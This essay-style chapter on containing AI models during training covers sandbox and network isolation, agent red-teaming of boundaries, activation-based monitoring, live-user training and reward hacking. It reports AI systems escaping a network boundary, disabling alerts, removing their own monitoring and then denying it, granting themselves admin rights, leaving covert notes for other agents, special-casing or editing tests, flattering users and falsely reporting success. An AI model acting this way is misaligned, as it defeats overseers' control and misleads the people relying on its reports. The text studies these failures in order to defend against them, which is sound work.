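The stronger isolation also applies to software that a model could compromise through the output it processes. This could include a program that unpacks the model's files or displays its logs, even though people don't usually think of such a program as part of the sandbox. OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model that it believed might have critical cyber capabilities. In August, engineers still had not moved many of these jobs to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

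### The September breach and the offline web

On 20 September, a research model in a training run used a misconfigured network service to gain limited internet access and consult a public chatbot.

At the time, the model was working in an offline web, where stored pages replaced the sites it was meant to use. Only the network rules could keep it from reaching other sites, and one of those rules was missing. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that describes the breach as a way out of this "offline world".

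The offline web may have contributed to the attempt. Diario TI reports that the model was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and that it tried outside search engines after the search tool in its environment returned nothing useful. The network blocked those requests, and the model kept looking. A fuller archive might have made the attempt unnecessary, but another model whose searches failed could still have used the same opening.

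OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and restricted the misconfigured service to approved requests. It also paused frontier training. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October.

Under OpenAI's current policy, its frontier models train without live internet access. They can still use browsers, coding tools and other applications, but they work with stored copies of web pages and simulated online environments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). They can exchange messages only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. Engadget reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use it. OpenAI intends to keep the policy until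 its safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't said what safeguards would be sufficient.

OpenAI enforces the boundary in layers. Its November post on managing risk lists sandboxes, virtual machines, and network controls that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that, according to the company, complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The model is therefore not allowed to use the internet, but the cluster keeps a few restricted connections for the people and programs that run it.

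### Setting agents against the boundary

OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own defences with teams of AI agents. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) reports that the agents worked in isolated copies of the research infrastructure, with extra monitoring. Their goals were to reach the live internet, access resources outside their permitted environment, and communicate with agents from which they should have been isolated. OpenAI gave them the infrastructure's source code, its settings and documentation about possible weaknesses. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens in total.

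In some tests, the researchers assumed that the inner defences had already failed and gave an agent full control of the machine that hosted its virtual machine. This is a sensible way to check the August rule. If an agent always starts inside an intact sandbox, a strong sandbox can stop every attack before it reaches the network perimeter, so weaknesses there go unnoticed.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, errors in OpenAI's settings, and the hidden channel through shared processor memory. They also found the weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access. According to Business Standard, OpenAI installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors. It also added checks for agents that try to collaborate across the boundary.

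Much of the affected software is widely used, including the Linux kernel and the isolation systems gVisor and Kata Containers. OpenAI contributed fixes to these projects. Another flaw was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A cluster with every official update installed could therefore still have had the flaw.

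OpenAI concluded overall that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is weaker than claiming that no route exists, because it allows for routes that are difficult to use and for easy ones that the monitors would detect. I think the weaker claim is more believable, but it means that OpenAI's confidence in the boundary depends partly on its monitoring.

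### Watching the model during training

OpenAI says the July breach showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Before the breach, it mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring of all RL training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools.

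The new system first uses small detectors, called activation classifiers, to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. Anything suspicious then goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any of its reasoning they can access and the sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

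A rough calculation shows why people can't do this work directly. DeepSeek's maths training, described earlier, used about 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt were 10,000 tokens long and a classifier wrongly flagged one token in a million, the run would produce about 53,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, checking them would take a person more than 26,000 hours.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model uses to generate the output being monitored. If generating rollouts takes 1,000 GPUs, monitoring them takes about another 200. The figure varies a lot between workloads. It is much larger than the percentage that Amazon's sandboxes added to its GPU costs, although the two percentages have different bases.

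When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default matters because people who want a run to continue might otherwise keep asking for more evidence.

The September breach tested this arrangement within weeks. Clubic reports that the highest-priority alert arrived less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and that a reviewer took it up three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the model continued for almost two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A 30-minute limit counted from the alert would have ended the run about 42 minutes after the first answer.

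Even if monitoring stops a breach on time, the model can act before then. At one command every ten seconds, it can issue 180 in half an hour, and some actions, such as sending a message, need only one. Monitoring can limit how long a breach lasts and help people repair the damage, but it can't replace a barrier that blocks the first request.

Models can also interfere with the monitoring. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened safeguards while doing internal programming work. One disabled alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitoring component and then denied it. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had treated ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. Although neither agent was in training, the incidents suggest that monitoring software should be kept outside the files that a monitored agent may edit, and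 that a second system should detect when the alerts stop.

Monitoring also works only if the model's reasoning and actions reveal misbehavior. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

### Safety cases and the stages of development

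OpenAI now uses safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Engineers have long used them for railways and nuclear plants. For a training run, the measures described so far suggest an argument with four steps:

1. The sandbox and virtual machine withstand attacks by models at least as capable as the one in training.
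2. If they fail, the network controls still block the internet.
3. If the model attacks the boundary, the monitors notice.
4. Someone, or an automatic system, stops the run before it does serious harm.

This is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own wording. The evidence now includes large-scale attacks by agents, and Clubic reports that OpenAI requires a simulated attack campaign before every frontier training run. These simulations mainly support the steps about the barriers. The September breach was a counterexample to the steps about the network and about stopping in time. A developer can test the stopping mechanism separately by deliberately triggering an alert and measuring how long the run continues.

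The argument also weakens as models improve. A campaign before the run uses the attackers available then, but the model in training may become more capable than they are. OpenAI concedes that stronger models may find weaknesses that current ones missed. It has reserved computing power to continue its tests, which partly addresses this concern.

The importance of each safeguard depends on the stage of development. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend. A finished model that works on employees' or customers' computers needs access to real files and websites, so no sandbox can isolate it completely. Alignment and the controls built into the surrounding product then become more important. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal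 Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

This order makes sense, but when a model that behaved well on an offline web moves to the live one, it has had little opportunity to misbehave there. Developers have to infer how it will act from tests that resemble the internet, and a model that can tell the tests from the real internet might behave better in them.

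### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also reduced access. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI described its offline web.

The October measure applied to evaluations and did not ban internet access in training. Evaluations are a reasonable place to start because developers often use them to find out how much damage a model could do, and may remove some of its usual safeguards to do so.

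### Disputes over cost and proof

After each breach, members of the public asked why the companies didn't simply disconnect their models. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer answered that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments, according to InfoCom. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered the problem solvable.

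Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune magazine that if a company physically disconnected its data centres, its research teams would practically have to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

Adler's point about location is a strong objection to physical disconnection but a weaker one to the arrangement OpenAI chose, in which researchers still control experiments remotely while the models see only the offline web. Remote control leaves a route into the cluster, and software has to keep the model from using it. His point about acting alone is harder to answer, because a company that isolates its models protects outsiders only from those models and bears the whole burden while its competitors continue with live access.

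*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, proposes stricter separation in facilities that protect finished models from theft by the most capable foreign states. These facilities would use strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND considers such facilities possible with existing technology but unsuitable for general use because of their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

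RL research would fit these limits poorly because its environments change constantly. Data diodes would also solve only part of the problem. A diode that let software packages in and nothing out would block the alerts along with the model's messages. Another diode could let the logs out, but they would still be a channel from the model to their readers. Such a design could still make the remaining channel much narrower and easier to inspect, and a developer might accept the inconvenience for its most dangerous experiments.

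Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own defences. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI safety, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a trial review of its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

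OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected future reviews to be more transparent.

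The trial covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it did not test the boundary that OpenAI built in the autumn. No outside group seems to have published a test of that boundary. An outside test matters because the company's main finding, that agents found no easy route out that the monitors would miss, comes from its own tests. To check that finding, an outside team would need to attack the current network and monitors together, then test them again after the repairs.

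## Training on live users

A developer can replace live web pages with stored ones during training, but needs real people to respond if the model is to learn from them. In live training, a company serves a model to its customers, turns their reactions into rewards and uses the rewards to update the weights. It then deploys the new version and repeats the process.

In live training, customers are part of the environment, so the model's output has to reach them before it can be scored. By the time a gradient update makes a bad answer less likely, a person has already read it and may have acted on it, whereas a bad command in a sandbox damages a disposable machine.

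### Old conversations and new ones

Developers can also train on records of past conversations, which exposes nobody to the model in training. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used WildChat, a dataset of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. Those users never saw the rewrites, and any effect ChatGPT's original answers had on them came before this training.

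With raw feedback, the method gained only 2.5 points on a test of how well answers suited individual users, compared with 23.4 points when the researchers first filtered out poor examples. Jin and colleagues expect major further gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't test this.

Meta has combined stored feedback with a live test. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected the heart reactions that people gave to its chatbot's messages, trained a reward model to predict them, and used that model in RL alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users talked to the resulting models only after this training, in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares their reactions.

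The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its helpfulness fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations early. If Meta had trained the next version on reactions from the test and kept repeating this, it would have been training on live users.

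### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor began as a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). One of the editor's models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

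Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. At 25%, programmers reject three suggestions for each one they accept, so the reward determines how many interruptions Cursor tolerates for each useful suggestion. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether the model moves to another part of the code.

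Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which requires samples from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore deploys the new version to its users and collects their reactions to its suggestions. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per version.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the previous model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. Programmers would get about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. These figures are the company's own, and Jain gives no sample size or margin of error.

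### Cursor's coding agent

Tab can only propose text, but Cursor's agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor extended live training to it in 2026:

1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens of interactions with users.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights.
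3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the new version.

One cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These results are also self-reported, without sample sizes or margins of error.

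Jackson and colleagues found two kinds of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer wrote an invalid tool call, and Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The policy gradient may explain this. When an attempt at a hard task earns a low reward, the update makes that attempt less likely and everything else slightly more likely, including invalid tool calls. Cursor discarded those calls, so no update made them less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and giving them a negative reward.

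In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward always favoured asking, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because people with real work to do notice when a model doesn't help them. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Their argument is reasonable for code that doesn't run, but it fails when users like the bad behaviour. It is also weaker for the clarifying questions, since a user who receives one may not know that the model could have made the edit. Cursor found that problem in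 its own statistics.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several revisions that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the revisions together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much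 on short-term feedback.

OpenAI used the ratings as one of several rewards in a single update, rather than training on them continuously, and tested the result before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model.

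By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback couldn't reverse any decisions they had already made on the withdrawn version's advice.

OpenAI then revised its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. With these changes, OpenAI treats users' approval as evidence it has to interpret, which seems right because users in the A/B test had approved of the fault.

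### Failures that users reward

Experiments with simulated users suggest that more training on approval can make such problems worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained chatbots on ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

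In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and some approved when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the chatbot learned to identify them from background details and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. The results show that selective manipulation can develop, but not how often it would with real customers, because the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour.

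Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when training continues for longer. In 127 runs lasting up to a year, small agents worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that saw only the user's request and reaction. In customer-service tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

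In the shopping tasks, users did know the result, but an earlier version of the judge mistook polite thanks for approval. Three of five agents that used it collapsed after the first night of training. Among the 97 two-week shopping runs, agents whose accepted attempts included more failures tended to perform worse by the end (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The agents had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Larger models may be less fragile, but they still can't learn from a reaction the user never had.

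### What can replace a sandbox

A developer who trains a model on live users can limit how many people a bad version affects and what it can do to them. Most of these measures prevent harm but can't undo it.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small user groups | Harm to people outside the group | Nothing for people inside it |
| Limits on actions | Harm from actions the version cannot take | Nothing directly, but the developer can allow only reversible actions |
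| Confirmation by the user | Harm that the user recognises in time | Nothing after the user approves |
| Tests before release | Harm from faults that the tests detect | Nothing |
| Rollback | Further harm from the faulty version | The change in the weights, but not its effects on people or other systems |

The measures work best together. If a model version may edit only files with a saved history, the user can restore a damaged file. Tab combines a narrow action with confirmation, because its suggestion changes nothing until the programmer presses a key. Even so, a programmer can accept code with a flaw that nobody notices for months.

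Testing on a small group works well for finding faults that affect everyone, but may miss faults that affect few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, there is a 13% chance that a random group of 100 contains none of them. A larger group will include some, but their reactions may hide the harm. Suppose manipulation raises approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 90% and changes nothing for anyone else. Average approval then rises by 0.8 percentage points, which would appear as an improvement in an A/B test. To find the harm, the developer would have to examine the conversations, especially those of the people whose reactions changed most.

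GitHub, which makes the rival coding assistant Copilot, uses a slower process. It trains dozens of candidate models a month for its edit suggestions and tests them on stored data, then with its own employees, before running A/B experiments with customers. Employees can report a fault before any customer sees it, though they may use the product differently from customers.

Rollback depends on how quickly someone notices a fault. OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update for two days before deciding something was wrong. In two days, Cursor could deploy nine more versions at a rate of one every five hours, each trained partly on reactions to the ones before. The developer would then have to work out which version introduced the problem. Restoring the last good version might not be enough, because the next update could bring the fault back if the bad versions' conversations stayed in the training data.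 Rollback also requires the developer to control the copies people use, and it loses that control once it releases the weights.

### Whether the gains justify the exposure

The best argument for live training is that people are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer Composer works on is much easier for a developer to reproduce than the person directing it. A language model can play that person, but, as with simulated websites, the agent may learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that neither human-written examples nor simulated environments can fully cover the variety of tasks that models encounter in use.

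Live training can supplement simulated training. Cursor's researchers say that simulated environments have worked very well for coding, and Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor first trained a useful model and then specialised it around real usage. The 2% to 3% improvements in how users received Composer's work came on top of that earlier training. They may be worth a lot to a company with many customers, but they are modest compared with what the model learned without live users.

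The people who use each new version first are the most exposed to its mistakes. Any deployed model makes mistakes, but live training adds to the risk because the model tries out different outputs on customers and developers have less time to test each version. Customers who receive bad suggestions may benefit from later versions, but they may not know that they are taking part in training.

Training on live users seems a fair exchange for code suggestions if Cursor tells its users about it, since most bad suggestions distract them only for a moment. It is much harder to justify for personal advice, where a user may welcome an answer that does lasting harm. Agents are somewhere in between. Composer's users now usually react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours. The feedback should then be clearer because users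 will be judging finished work, but the agent will also have run many more commands before they react to any of them.

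## What passes through the sandbox: rewards and learned behaviour

Deleting a sandbox removes its files and programs, but not what the model learned there. The rewards have already changed the weights, which the developer keeps. Every training sandbox has to let rewards affect the weights in this way.

OpenAI found an example when it reviewed its training after the July breach. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It used a flaw in this testing service to reach the hidden copy, then submitted the original code as its own work. The attempt earned a positive reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. The agent didn't need the internet for any of this, so it could have learned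 the same behaviour in a sandbox with no outside connections.

### What one score can teach

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents, built mainly at Huawei. The system gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't, so the grader supplies at most one bit of information per rollout. But the update applies to everything the model wrote during the rollout, which averaged about 91,000 tokens by the end of one training run.

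As a result, the model picked up habits that nobody had scored. During that run, the share of rollouts in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. These habits probably helped it pass the tests. It also picked up a less useful habit. In tests on separate tasks, the share of attempts in which it used up its budget by repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

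Cheating can spread in the same way. If 3 of 16 attempts solve a task honestly and a fourth fools the grader, all four score 1 and get the same advantage of about +1.73, so the update reinforces the cheating attempt as strongly as each honest one.

### Where the tests sit

Suppose a programming task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of its tests wrongly treats 7 as not prime, so no correct function can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks in this way and told models to follow the written specification, so any pass showed that a model had cheated. GPT-5, the best-performing model they tested, passed 76% of the software-repair tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests.

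The models cheated in several ways. Some edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others redefined equality so that any answer matched the expected one, or counted how often a test called the function and changed the answer based on the count. The simplest method that didn't involve editing the tests was special-casing, which here means adding a line that returns "not prime" when the input is 7.

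Which of these methods work depends on where the developer puts the tests:

- If the model can edit the test file and the grader runs the edited version, the model can just change the expected answer.
- If the model can read the file but the grader restores the original before scoring, editing achieves nothing. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Special-casing still works, because the model can see the answers it has to produce.
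- If the model never sees the tests, cheating falls almost to zero. But the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, probably because tests help to explain what a task requires.

A developer can combine these arrangements by showing the model some tests and using different ones for the reward. Ghosh (2026) checked agents similarly in *Truthgate*. Each agent worked in a container with visible tests it could edit. After the container stopped, the host machine copied the agent's files and ran the original, correct tests in a fresh container.

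Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the visible tests on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 21.7%. Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of these passes used special-casing, and no model left an edited test behind, so a read-only test file would not have prevented any of them. All of them failed the hidden tests. Cheating was not always a last resort, since in 16 of the 55 cases that Ghosh analysed, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests.

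Hidden tests are only as good as their coverage of the specification. If no test uses the number 7, a function that gives the wrong answer only for 7 still earns the full reward. The grading environment also needs protection from the submitted work, as Amazon's engineers found when an agent's patch included a configuration file that changed how the tests ran.

Protecting the grader from the model need not make honest work harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that a set of these protections cut the rate of cheating by tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the individual measures, stronger boundaries around the evaluation reduced cheating most, followed by reduced access to files. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers let models write to their own evaluator to study cheating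 in the models' internal activity. They acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions on the tests is generally simpler than intervening in that activity.

Developers also have to protect graders against models that don't exist yet. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models, with enough computing time, can repair graders so that stronger agents exploit them less often. The repaired graders still accepted most legitimate solutions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a grader can be made secure against every stronger model.

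A second language model can grade both how the agent worked and whether the tests passed. In Ghosh's experiments, a model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. When asked to write a final report, the agents named the special case in all 55 reports. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases.

Subtracting reward whenever a report admits to cheating could teach the model to stop admitting it. Ghosh cites earlier research in which a monitor that read models' reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. When a model was trained too much against the first monitor, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

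### LEGO-RL's protections

Du and colleagues found six ways in which their rewards could fail to measure the agent's work. In three, the agent took a shortcut, and in the other three, the environment produced a score that had little to do with what the agent did.

| Problem | How often, before the protections | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the answer in the project's history | 4.6% to 20.5% | Hide the history during the attempt and restore it for grading |
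| Agent downloads the known repair | 1.9% | Network rules in a separate program that the agent cannot change |
| Agent edits the tests | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| Grader applies the known repair itself | 2.5% of inspected tasks | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grader needs the network | Not measured | Package everything the tests need in advance |
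| Project is only partly built | Not measured | Stop and report a setup failure instead of a zero score |

A software project's history may include the fix that its human developers eventually made. An agent that finds the fix can copy it without leaving the sandbox, so the history must be hidden. LEGO-RL reduces the history to a single version while the agent works, then restores it in full in case the tests need it.

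The separate network program runs with privileges that the agent lacks. Arctic-SWE likewise enforced its block at the network level because the model could change its own settings. This block also protects the reward. Downloading a published repair may not harm anyone else's computer, but it would teach the model to look for answers instead of working them out.

Packaging the test dependencies prevents a different error, in which a correct repair may score zero because grading has to download something and the connection fails. If the grader fails every attempt at a task, the model learns nothing from it and the computing time is wasted. Intermittent failures are worse because they make some attempts look better than others for reasons unrelated to the model. LEGO-RL therefore excludes rollouts that end in infrastructure failures from the update. This removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts,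 depending on the agent software.

The trained model's score on a standard set of software-repair tasks rose by 5.8 to 9.4 percentage points with three agent programs. However, Du and colleagues ran each main configuration only once, and they say their protections deal with the failures they saw but do not rule out others.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A broken task can train a model to cheat even if the model almost never cheats. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at the same task. If an honest solution is impossible and no attempt cheats, all 16 score 0 and the group's scores don't change the model. If one attempt cheats successfully, it is the only success, so its advantage is about +3.87, while each of the 15 honest failures has an advantage of −0.26. Cheating is therefore the only behaviour the task can reinforce. If each attempt has a 1% chance of cheating successfully, about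 15% of groups will contain at least one successful cheat.

OpenAI created some of these tasks by accident. In one, a spreadsheet exercise referred to online documents that the agent did not have permission to access. In another, the agent had to set a particular time on a post on a locally hosted social media site, which offered no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. The model received a positive reward in cases like this one. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to find them all in large training runs.

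After the breach, OpenAI searched its records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for it. During the run, agents had probed out of bounds at a rising rate, looking for hidden files or grading code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of their tools. Rewards had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the model did in its cybersecurity evaluations. The explanation is consistent with how policy gradients work, but it comes from a review after the event, and OpenAI has not reported a comparison with the same model trained without those rewards.

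The evaluation also contained many tasks that may have had no solution. Before the breach, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Because this was an evaluation, the tasks didn't update the weights, but they show what the trained model did when it got stuck. Difficulty may explain part of this, since the agents that reasoned for longest were also more likely to use the board.

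Some agents kept working after they had found the right answer. They had read the evaluation's public code and expected the grader to also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's own version made no such check, so the extra work could not have improved their scores. A model can act on a guess about how a grader works even when the grader is out of its reach.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

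OpenAI is extending the use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. With such a grader, a model can learn something useful from an impossible task. If 4 of 16 attempts correctly report the fault and score 1, while the rest score 0, each correct report has an advantage of +1.73.

The grader still has to detect cheating. If a fifth attempt in the same group cheats and also scores 1, its advantage is about +1.48. That is much less than +3.87, but it still makes cheating more likely.

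The new reward could also teach a model to give up too easily. Suppose a correct report earns 1, a false one earns 0, and the model solves half of the tasks that work. If q is the chance that the task is broken, reporting a fault earns q on average and trying to solve the task earns (1 − q) ÷ 2. Reporting a fault earns more whenever q is above one third. If a false report earns −0.5 instead, this threshold rises to one half. The developer therefore has to know which tasks are broken, and could include some deliberately broken ones, like those in ImpossibleBench, to provide clear examples.

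Letting models hand a task back can reduce cheating even without further training. Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging the task for a person. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Giving models several chances to submit raised average cheating from 33% to 38%, but it also raised success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

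Another approach is to remove suspect tasks before training. Du and colleagues had a model try each task four times and kept the tasks it solved one to three times. The model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the original pool. Training on the screened tasks brought improvement, while training on an unscreened sample of the same size did not. Screening removes many impossible tasks, but also hard ones that a stronger model could learn from. And if the test model cheats, a task with no honest solution will look solvable.

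### Behaviour that spreads to other settings

Reward hacking is a bigger problem if learning to cheat on one kind of programming task makes a model misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether this happens. According to Ghosh's summary, reward hacks that a model learns in real production coding environments can lead to broader misbehaviour. *From Rebound to Remedy* groups the study with experiments that deliberately make hacking possible, so the study is better evidence that the behaviour can spread than of how often it spreads in ordinary training.

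OpenAI's review describes a similar pattern in communication between agents. OpenAI trains its models to divide work using an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without this tool left notes for each other in shared systems, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of the legitimate teamwork. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data between separate tasks, rose sharply.

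Instructions can suppress learned behaviour without removing it. Adding "This session is recorded" to Sonnet's system prompt reduced its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 6, and telling it not to special-case tests reduced this to 1. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use. These changes did not alter the weights, so a model run without them may behave as it did before.

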